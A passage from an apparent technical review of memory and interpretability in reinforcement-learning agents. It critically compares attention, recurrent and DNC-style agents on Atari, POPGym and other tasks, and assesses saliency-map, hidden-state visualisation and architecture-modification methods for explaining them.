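The LSTM agent's training seems to have failed often, so its median is weaker evidence for attention than it appears. In 19 games, it scored below 30% while the feedforward agent scored above 100%. In most of the others, the two agents' scores were fairly close. The LSTM's median of 45.0% falls between these groups, and the agent did not score near 45% in any game. Both agents use the same type of vision network, and an LSTM can learn to pass on its current input and ignore the past, so it should roughly match the feedforward agent when training works.

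| Game | Attention | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 206.9% | 271.8% | 0.3% |
| Asterix | 9,922.0% | 6,827.5% | 0.7% |
| Pong | 118.1% | 118.1% | 2.0% |
| Q*bert | 207.7% | 160.6% | 1.2% |
| Battle Zone | 2.1% | 151.9% | 216.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% |
| Kangaroo | 0.6% | 178.9% | 174.1% |
| Tennis | 0.7% | 307.4% | 153.5% |

In the games in the last four rows, the attention agent barely improved on random play, while both baselines beat the human score. Battle Zone is especially surprising because Mott and colleagues used it as one of six games for choosing their training settings. They selected the settings that worked best on most of the six, so a failure on one could go uncorrected. They don't describe a separate search for the baselines, which may therefore have used settings chosen for the attention agent.

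The feedforward agent is the more informative baseline, and the attention agent's advantage over it is small. Of the 57 games, each agent scored higher in 26, and they tied in five. The attention agent's median is higher because its scores in the middle of the range are larger. Mott and colleagues also trained single agents on all the games at once, and there the feedforward agent scored higher in 34 games and the attention agent in 22.

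These results support the researchers' modest claim that the attention agent is competitive. They don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the baselines also use a different vision network, which is deeper and lacks the attention agent's recurrent layer. An agent with the same vision core and no bottleneck would be a better control.

Atari is also a poor test of memory. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) point out that most of the games are fully or nearly fully observable. An agent can usually work out how fast something is moving from the last four frames. Even games with several rooms, such as Montezuma's Revenge, display the player's score and inventory. The feedforward agent's good results fit this view.

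### Thirteen memory models on the same tasks

POPGym is the broadest evidence against the claims for external memory. Morad and colleagues built 15 partially observable tasks with small, simple observations and three difficulty levels each. They trained 13 models on them with PPO, three times per model and level, and scored each run by the highest average reward the agent reached during training. All scores lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the average scores for eight of the models, with and without the maze tasks.

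| Model | All tasks | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| IndRNN, a recurrent network with simpler connections | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network, the simplest recurrent design | 0.249 | 0.224 |
| FART, a transformer with a fixed-size state | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless network | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| DNC | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| S4D, a state-space model | −0.180 | −0.119 |

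The GRU ranked first and the DNC eleventh of 13, just behind a network with no memory. The DNC was still eleventh when Morad and colleagues left out the mazes. They note that this ranking contradicts results from supervised learning, where the DNC and several other newer models clearly outperform LSTMs and GRUs.

The individual tasks indicate that the DNC mostly failed to learn to use its memory. These are average scores on the easy versions of five tasks:

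| Task | DNC | GRU | LSTM | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sequence of cards | −0.489 | −0.283 | −0.312 | −0.470 |
| Report how often a value has appeared | −0.913 | 0.177 | 0.509 | −0.847 |
| Minesweeper | 0.293 | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.251 |
| Balance a pole with hidden positions and noise | 0.615 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.515 |
| Escape a maze | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.961 |

The card task resembles the copying tasks that DNCs solved in 2016, when supervised training gave them the correct output at every step. The DNC learned the card task only from rewards, and it did no better than the memoryless network. This suggests that the training method was the problem, since the architecture can copy a sequence.

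POPGym also puts the DNC at a disadvantage in three ways. Morad and colleagues limited every model's stored state to 256 numbers so that no model could keep every observation. That is plenty for a GRU, but it limits the DNC's memory to 16 rows of 16 numbers. MERLIN's memory in the 3D tasks holds 540,000 numbers. The DNC trained for 10 million steps, while the other models trained for 15 million. Finally, the researchers chose one set of training settings by trial and error on two simple recall tasks and used it for every model.

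The result is therefore a reason to be wary of small DNCs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and standard settings, but it is weaker evidence about large, carefully tuned ones. The same caution applies to state-space models, which update their hidden state with a fixed linear rule and can process long sequences quickly. Morad and colleagues report that S4D, one such model, was unstable and often crashed, and suggest that it needs further tuning before use in reinforcement learning.

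### Well-tuned recurrence and later designs

Other work also indicates that plain recurrence is a strong competitor. Morad and colleagues report that Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov showed in 2022 that general sequence models match or beat memory methods designed for reinforcement learning and are simpler to implement. In most of the 2022 study's 21 environments, one of several possible worlds applies for the whole episode, and the agent needs to work out which one and remember it. A hidden vector is well suited to this, so the finding doesn't contradict the DNC's advantage on tasks with dozens of separate facts.

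The POPGym ranking also doesn't cover newer memory agents, such as ELMUR from 2025 or the agent with summary slots in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* from 2026. Both use attention over a small number of memory slots, without the DNC's usage values or temporal links, so the DNC's low score is weak evidence about them. They would need their own comparison with a tuned GRU, on tasks where a network without memory has been shown to fail.

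Morad and colleagues' maze results show why that last condition matters. The memoryless network scored best on almost all the maze tasks, and on the hardest exploration maze it scored 0.858, while the LSTM scored −0.206. An agent can cover most mazes by following the walls, and a little randomness in its actions gets it out of loops. Memory may even slow such an agent's learning by giving it more to train. The 2025 benchmark suite with the short T-maze addresses this problem by focusing on "memory-improvable" domains.

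A network given only the current time step is another useful control. Morad and colleagues found that it nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task that hid positions from the agent. It had no record of past observations but could learn a schedule of actions. Wayne and colleagues tested only agents with memory in their 3D tasks, so their results don't show how well an agent could do with exploration habits or timing alone.

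### Where explicit memory helps

External memory has its clearest advantage when an agent must store many unrelated items and later retrieve a few of them from a partial description. Traversing a new graph and recalling one of ten goals both have this structure. The items change in every episode, so the network can't learn them in advance. It may need any of them later, so it can't safely discard any.

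Recurrent networks do better when the agent needs a running summary. In the noisy pole-balancing task, each observation is unreliable, so the agent has to combine many of them to estimate the pole's motion. The GRU and even the simple Elman network scored at least 0.99 on the easy version, compared with 0.615 for the DNC. A recurrent update can add each observation to an estimate and let older ones fade. An agent that writes every observation to a separate row has a longer record, but it still has to learn how to combine the observations.

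Counting falls between these two cases. In the easy version of POPGym's counting task, the LSTM scored 0.509. In the medium version, which requires more counts, it fell to −0.538 and the GRU to −0.528. A network that knew only the time step scored −0.519, so the recurrent networks were getting little benefit from what they had seen. The DNC scored −0.907, the same as the memoryless network, although a memory with one row per value should help here by letting the agent update each count separately.

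The card-matching game shows a similar pattern with different agents. On POPGym's easy version, the GRU scored −0.039, barely better than the memoryless network's −0.050, and the LSTM scored slightly worse, at −0.080. This agrees with RL-LSTM's failure in Wayne and colleagues' version, even though POPGym's cards need no image recognition. Two other models learned something, with IndRNN reaching 0.142 and a convolutional network that looks at the last four observations reaching 0.253. In the medium version, all the models did poorly, and the best score was −0.157.

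Explicit memory can help on tasks like these, but only if training teaches the agent what to write to the matrix. The DNC learned this from correct answers in the graph tasks and from a long curriculum in the block puzzle. MERLIN learned it from predicting its observations. RL-MEM had the same number of rows as MERLIN but no such training signal, and it scored no better than an LSTM. A trace from an agent like RL-MEM would still show read weights at every step, even though its scores provide no evidence that the reads helped.

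## Changing the architecture or visualising an unmodified agent

A plain GRU agent often scores as well as an agent with external memory, or better, which is a good reason to keep it and try to understand it after training. In post-hoc visualisation, researchers record what happens inside a trained network without changing its design, so its scores stay the same. The alternative is to train a new agent with a part that people can read. This may lower the scores, and the fairest test is to compare two agents that differ only in that part.

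### The hidden vector as a picture

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) describes a tool for inspecting a trained agent's hidden vector. The test agent plays in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter Doom. It has a 90-degree first-person view and must collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue soul-sphere. Each correct item earns 0.5 points, and picking one up out of order kills the agent, so it has to keep track of what it has collected. It would also benefit from remembering where it saw the remaining items, because the walls, the items and its own starting position are random.

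The agent has three convolutional layers, a GRU with 128 elements, and a linear layer that turns the GRU's hidden vector into scores for five movements. DRLViz draws the hidden vector at each time step as a column of 128 coloured cells and places the columns side by side, so each row shows one element's values over the whole episode. The values lie between −1 and 1, with negative values in blue, positive values in orange, and values near zero in grey. An episode of 525 steps produces 67,200 cells.

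Unlike the rows of an external memory, these elements have no recorded writes linking them to a moment in the episode, so the analyst has to search for the interesting ones. DRLViz can sort the elements by total activation, $\sum_t |h_{t,i}|$, or by how much they change between steps, $\sum_t |h_{t,i} - h_{t+1,i}|$. It can also pick out elements whose average during a chosen interval differs from their average outside it. The analyst chooses the interval on the heat map, on a map of the agent's path, or by circling points on a t-SNE plot of the hidden vectors. Timelines under the heat map show facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view, and the analyst can drag a timeline over the heat map to look for elements that switch on and off with it.

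The "decision ambiguity" timeline is less informative than its label suggests, because a completely certain agent still scores 0.84 on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). Ambiguity is defined as one minus the variance of the action probabilities, and with five actions that variance can't exceed 0.16.

Sorting by activation also assumes that elements with high activations are in use. Jaunet and colleagues argue that modern training methods make exceptions very unlikely. But an element that stays at 0.9 for the whole episode would rank near the top, although it carries no information about what happened. An element's direct contribution to an action's score is its value times a weight in the final layer, so an exact breakdown is possible, as it is for a DNC's reads. Jaunet and colleagues considered adding gradients, which would capture those weights, but saw no easy way to do so while keeping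 the display usable.

### What three analysts found

Three researchers who build such agents tried the tool. Each watched a ten-minute demonstration, explored recorded episodes for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and discussed the experience.

The first expert found two elements that changed four steps before the agent picked up the health pack and kept their new values until the end of the episode. He interpreted them as flags showing that the agent had the health pack. This doesn't fully fit the timing, because a record of the pickup can't precede it. The elements might instead have signalled that the agent was about to reach the health pack, or that the soul-sphere was the next target. He also saw the agent enter the same dead end twice and turn right until it faced the way out, and he concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. However, the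 information may have been present but unused.

The third expert checked his idea against other episodes. In the first, one element was negative until the green armour came into view and positive from then on, so it seemed to record whether the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, however, the element started near zero. That episode began with no armour in view, while the first had begun with the red armour in view. In a third episode, the green armour was visible from the start and the element was positive throughout. He decided that the element encoded whether the agent had seen any armour. It then stayed positive after the agent had collected the green armour, so he added that it also encoded having collected it. Each revision fitted the episodes he had looked at but made the description more complicated. A better test would be to predict the element's values in new episodes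 before looking at them.

The second expert noticed that the agent seemed to ignore the soul-sphere when it appeared too early, with no visible change in the saliency map or the hidden vector. Once the agent had the other three items, both changed when the soul-sphere appeared. All three experts concluded that the agent pursued one item at a time and stored which items it had collected, but not where it had seen the others. This is a sensible reading, but the heat map is poor evidence that the agent did not store those positions. The hidden vector could encode a position through changes across many elements that are too small to see, but that a decoder might still recover.

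The evaluation measured whether experts found the tool useful and could form hypotheses with it, but not whether their explanations were correct or whether they did better than with their usual method of replaying videos and printing out values. All three experts rated the t-SNE plot as the most useful view and found it hard to zoom in on selected elements. The first expert had designed the agent and the task and had helped to design the tool, so his success is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. Jaunet and colleagues describe the findings as hints that need testing outside DRLViz.

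The researchers did intervene once, on an easier game in which the agent survives by collecting health packs and avoiding poison. When they kept the most active half of this agent's 512 hidden elements and set the rest to zero, it survived for an average of 494 steps instead of 504 and collected 37.9 health packs instead of 37.6. The more active half was therefore sufficient for nearly normal play. But setting an element to zero changes little if its value was already close to zero, and the researchers didn't test a random half or the less active half, so perhaps almost any 256 elements would have been enough.

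### Blurred frames and impossible images

DRLViz can also overlay a saliency map on the agent's view. One way to make such a map is to blur the frame one area at a time, as Mott and colleagues did to check their attention maps. This perturbation method works on any agent that takes an image as input.

If the probabilities of three actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and blurring one area changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared-difference formula that Mott and colleagues used gives that area a saliency of ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. The saliency would be the same if the blur changed the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A bright area on the saliency map therefore affects the output, but the map doesn't show whether that area made the chosen action more or less likely.

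Two other methods are Jacobian saliency, which uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, and object saliency, which recognises whole objects, such as enemies, and covers them with the background colour.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that the game would never draw a blurred frame. Blurring changes the pixels but not the state of the game, and the network's response may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. They propose changing the state of the game instead and letting the game draw the new frame. They did this with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The change has to preserve the concept being tested. For example, a tunnel through a wall of bricks is still a tunnel after the whole wall has moved sideways.

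Before running their own tests, they examined how researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 claims equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and none of the nine claims based on attention maps did. Some claims seemed impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

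Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims so that an experiment could refute them. Each claim should name the salient concept, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A skilled player opens a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can destroy the upper rows from behind. A saliency map of a trained agent was bright around a partly finished tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The saliency at the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

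The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position, and the map doesn't support a general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. But the experiment measured the saliency map, not the agent's play. The agent might aim at tunnels only in some positions, or aim at all of them using different pixels each time. Testing the claim would require counting how often the ball went into the tunnel at each position.

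The second test used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have learned which move goes with which score. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, mostly because it died early, and some did much more harm than others. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern in every case. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

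The agent played differently when the score display changed, so the display mattered, as its brightness on the map suggested. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt its play most.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for most of the five enemies. The fourth enemy's correlation was −0.275, far too strong to be chance, so Atrey and colleagues are not quite right to say there was none. (The value printed for the second enemy, −0.298, doesn't fit its p-value of 0.35. A value of −0.030 would.) When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. The fourth enemy's distance and saliency probably varied together for some other reason, such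 as the part of the grid the player was in.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but unreliable as explanations. They tested all three kinds of map, but only on feedforward agents in two games. They warn that repeated interventions would work badly on a recurrent agent because earlier ones stay in its memory. An experimenter could avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the game and the agent's hidden vector before each intervention.

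The same approach would help test the hypotheses from DRLViz. If the ViZDoom agent uses the first expert's two elements to track whether it has the health pack, setting them to their later values before it collects the pack should send it straight to the soul-sphere, which would kill it. If it still goes for the health pack, these elements alone don't determine its next target.

### One extra module in an Atari agent

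*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) makes a small change to a standard Atari network. After the last convolutional layer, an added module computes one positive number for each cell of the image grid and multiplies the cell's features by it. The rest of the network is unchanged. To draw the saliency map, the researchers spread each number over the pixels that feed into its cell.

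This version, called Sparse, gives coarse maps because each cell covers a large area. A second version, Dense, has a finer grid and gives much sharper maps. To fit Dense into the graphics processor's memory, the researchers had to sum the features over the whole grid before passing them on (sum-pooling). They also trained a Sparse version with sum-pooling, so the effect of the finer grid can be separated from the effect of the summing. The table shows average scores over five training runs per game.

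| Game | Baseline | Sparse | Sparse with summing | Dense with summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The Sparse agent matched or beat the baseline in every game except BeamRider, where it was about 5% behind. Its apparent advantage in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation was 13,230. The results support the claim that the module does not harm play in these games, but not that it improves play.

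The Dense agent kept only 12% of the baseline score in BeamRider and 40% in Space Invaders, though it matched the baseline in Ms. Pacman. Nikulin and colleagues describe its scores as slightly lower, which understates the loss. Much of the loss seems to come from summing the grid, since the Sparse agent also got worse in all six games when the researchers added this step. Summing discards the positions of objects, and in Breakout the agent needs to know where the ball and paddle are. It also gives the network far fewer parameters, which may account for some of the drop. With summing in both, the Dense agent scored higher than the Sparse one in four games, so sharper maps don't appear to lower the score in themselves. Mott and colleagues preserved some position information by adding their spatial basis before the sum, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try this.

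The Sparse module doesn't hurt performance because it passes every cell on to the next layer, but for the same reason its map guarantees little about which cells the agent uses. The next layer has its own weights for each cell. If the module multiplies a cell by 0.1 and the next layer's weights for that cell are ten times as large, the cell contributes as much as if the module had multiplied it by 1. The module's numbers also aren't shares of attention, because they don't add up to a fixed total. Dividing them by their sum lowered the score from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pacman and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest, but caused no consistent loss in the other games.

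In Breakout, the Dense agent's map focused on the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete. Nikulin and colleagues took this to suggest that the agent regarded shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. Atrey and colleagues tested nearly the same claim by shifting the bricks, and that test is still needed when the map is built into the agent.

### Comparing the maps with human gaze

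Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with eye-tracking recordings of people playing five of the games. Two of the several measures they used are easy to interpret. Normalised scanpath saliency rescales the map to an average of zero and takes its mean value at the points where people looked, so a score of 0 is no better than chance. Shuffled AUC measures how well the map separates the points people looked at in a frame from those they looked at in other frames. This corrects for people's habit of looking at the same parts of the screen, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

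| Game | Scanpath, Sparse | Scanpath, Dense | Shuffled AUC, Sparse | Shuffled AUC, Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The results don't support the close match to human attention described in the paper's introduction. On the shuffled measure, the Sparse agent scores near or below chance in four of the five games. The Dense agent does better on that measure except in Space Invaders, where it scores below chance on both measures. The two measures also give conflicting results for Ms. Pacman. The researchers found no clear winner among the designs they tested.

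A close match would make the maps more plausible but not more faithful. An agent may play well by attending to things that people ignore, as the single-region agent did in DoomTakeCover.

### Repairing the DNC's addressing

In the DNC, some features that make a trace hard to read also cause the network to make mistakes. Csordás and Schmidhuber changed three of them. The first was the content lookup, in which the stored data lower the similarity of a matching row. They let the controller produce a mask $m$ and multiplied both the key and the row by it before the comparison:

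$$D(k \circ m,\; M[n] \circ m)$$

The mask's entries lie between 0.1 and 1. In the earlier example of a row with a tag of 1 and data of length 3, a search for the tag alone gave a similarity of 0.32. If the mask is 1 for the tag and 0.1 for the data, the data shrink to length 0.3 and the similarity rises to 0.96.

The second change empties a row when the network releases it, so old contents no longer compete with new ones. The third sharpens the weightings that follow temporal links by raising each weight to a power $s$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. With $s = 3$, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. This makes the read more precise if the largest weight is on the right row. If noise has put it on the wrong row, the trace will show an even larger weight on that row.

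The mask is also a new kind of trace, because it shows which part of a row the network is searching by. An ordinary DNC trace shows which rows matched, but not what the match was based on. In one task, the network stored pairs of items, then had to find the second item from the first, and later the first from the second. When the direction switched, the mask changed to emphasise an almost complementary set of parts.

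Csordás and Schmidhuber trained versions with different combinations of the changes on the bAbI questions, which shows roughly what each one contributed.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified DNC | 16.9 ± 5.2% |
| All three changes | 11.0 ± 3.8% |
| All except masking | 15.3 ± 3.5% |
| All except emptying released rows | 10.5 ± 1.9% |
| All except sharper links | 9.5 ± 1.6% |

Masking accounts for most of the improvement. The version without sharper links did best, though its lead over the full version was small compared with the variation between runs. The facts needed to answer a bAbI question are often separated by irrelevant sentences, so reading memory in the order it was written helps little.

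Sharper links helped when the network had to copy a series of sequences in order. On a version of this task that the original DNC couldn't solve, a network with sharper links and emptied rows reached zero error. As noted earlier, the network without sharper links relied on content lookup. When given the same input, a network that differed only in having sharper links followed the forward links through every sequence. Its trace is easier to interpret because the read head moves along the rows in the order they were written.

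### Constraining the controller

A controller with a hidden state can carry information that doesn't appear in the memory trace. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, restricted that state to improve generalization, not to make the trace more complete. They suspected that DNCs fail on long inputs because the controller drifts into states it never reached in training.

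They tried two constraints on the LSTM's cell state, which persists from step to step. Compression passes the state through a tanh function after each update, which keeps every element between −1 and 1. Regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty that falls as the five most similar pairs of states in an episode become more similar. This encourages the controller to return to states it has already visited.

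Ofner and Kern trained all their networks on inputs of 5 to 15 items, with a memory of 50 rows. The table shows the longest input on which the median of ten networks still scored above 95%. The constrained version combines compression with regularisation, and the stateless version has a feedforward controller.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Constrained LSTM | Stateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort numbers | 23 | 48 | 39 |
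| Copy a sequence | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 37 | 31 |
| Add two sequences | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| Shift a sequence by half its length | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Evaluate a logical formula | 32 | 29 | 0 |
| Find a number's positions | 18 | 17 | 6 |

The constraints roughly doubled the usable length for sorting and copying and made little difference to the last four tasks. The constrained networks also used a variant of the LSTM, but on the sorting task this variant did no better than an ordinary LSTM without the constraints. Ofner and Kern then gave the trained networks 500 rows instead of 50. The constrained networks could now copy 150 items and add sequences of 400, while those with an ordinary LSTM managed 10 and 60.

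Plots of the controller's state also became easier to read in many cases. An ordinary LSTM moved to a new state at every step as it read a list to be sorted. With compression, the LSTM kept returning to five clusters of states, and the task used five different numerals. Ofner and Kern suggest that each cluster handled one numeral, much as a program loops over a fixed set of cases. A controller that keeps returning to the same few states may also store less of the sequence in its own state, which would make the memory trace a better guide to what the network remembers. The plots don't prove this, since small differences within a cluster could still hold information.

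Such loops aren't a reliable sign that a network will handle longer inputs. Some constrained networks had them in the search task but did no better on it. In the sorting task, networks with both constraints had many different patterns, yet all the networks performed almost perfectly.

The stateless controller is the easiest to interpret because it can't keep a hidden copy of the input. It did very well at copying but failed at logic, shifting and search, even for lengths that occurred in training. These results show that ruling out a hidden copy by removing the controller's state can make the agent fail at tasks that need that state.

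### Reading one row at a time

Soft attention blends memory rows, so even an accurate trace can leave it unclear which row mattered. *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture* (Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters, 2019) presents a network that reads exactly one row at a time. Its tasks include Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The network has to build a search tree by repeatedly taking a stored board position, applying a move and storing the result until it finds the goal.

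The architecture has two linked memories. One holds board positions, and the other holds control information that determines which row to use in both. A separate module applies the controller's chosen move to the board position the network has just read. The controller cannot supply a different board, so every new position comes from a single known row, which makes the trace unusually informative.

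Choosing one row isn't differentiable, so the researchers trained the controller with an evolution strategy like the patch agent's. In one run, after training on puzzles that took up to 15 steps, the network solved one that required 330,631 steps without further training. After the researchers retrained only the modules that handle board positions, the same controller also solved sliding-block puzzles and a robot stacking task.

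The trace follows the search algorithm partly because the network was trained to follow it. While the network built the tree, its training score gave twice as much credit for reading the correct board position as for choosing the correct move. The trace is therefore good evidence that the network carried out the prescribed search, but not that a network would discover this search from reward alone.

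Tanneberg and colleagues report that an ordinary DNC couldn't solve even the first level. This comparison doesn't show how much hard addressing contributed, because the DNC also lacked the separate modules and learned by a different method. Their results do show that a network restricted to one memory row at a time can handle very long computations, at least when someone has divided the task into suitable parts in advance.

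### When readability has a cost

In these cases, a readable design lowered performance when it removed something the task needed. Summing the image grid discarded the object positions that Nikulin and colleagues' agents needed. Removing the controller's state ruined performance on logic and search but not on copying. Mott and colleagues' agent got lower scores on most tasks with fixed queries, which can't respond to the policy's state.

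The Sparse attention module did not lower the score because it left all the original paths in place. This also meant that later layers could undo its weights, which weakened the guarantee that the map shows what the network uses. An unchanged score is therefore no reason to trust the map, and a design that restricts the network more may be worth a lower score if it rules out those other paths.

Readability and performance improved together when the untidy trace was a symptom of a fault. When a lookup confuses the tag with the data, the network gives weight to the wrong row, and the trace misleads its reader too. Constraining the controllers also improved both, because controllers that drifted through ever new states were harder to describe and less reliable on long inputs. In La Rosa and colleagues' simplified DNC, removing the temporal links likewise made the trace simpler and improved performance.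 Sharper links helped with copying but not with bAbI, so whether such a constraint helps depends on the task.

These comparisons cover only scores. Comparing faithfulness would mean applying the same intervention to both versions, for example by swapping a row in the original and the repaired DNC and checking how often each trace predicted the change in output.

### What each route can miss

Post-hoc visualisation makes obvious patterns easier to find than subtle ones. An analyst using DRLViz will more easily notice an element that switches from blue to orange than a pattern spread over 50 elements, and the timelines show only quantities that someone thought to calculate. The method also can't guarantee that an element means the same thing throughout an episode. Its great advantage is that analysts can study the agent they want to understand and test any resulting hypothesis on that same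 agent.

A modified agent may offer better guarantees, but studying it explains only its own behaviour, not the original's. Csordás and Schmidhuber's two copying networks received the same input and differed only in the sharpness of their links, yet one found its place by content and the other by following the order of writing. Studying the readable network would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the other one worked.

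Similar scores don't remove this problem. Before using the Sparse agent as a guide to the baseline Atari agent, a researcher would have to check that both react the same way to changes such as a shifted tunnel. Even then, the map would only suggest hypotheses to test on the baseline. If the researcher can still choose which agent to use, it is simpler to use the readable one, and the main question is how much performance they are willing to give up for it.
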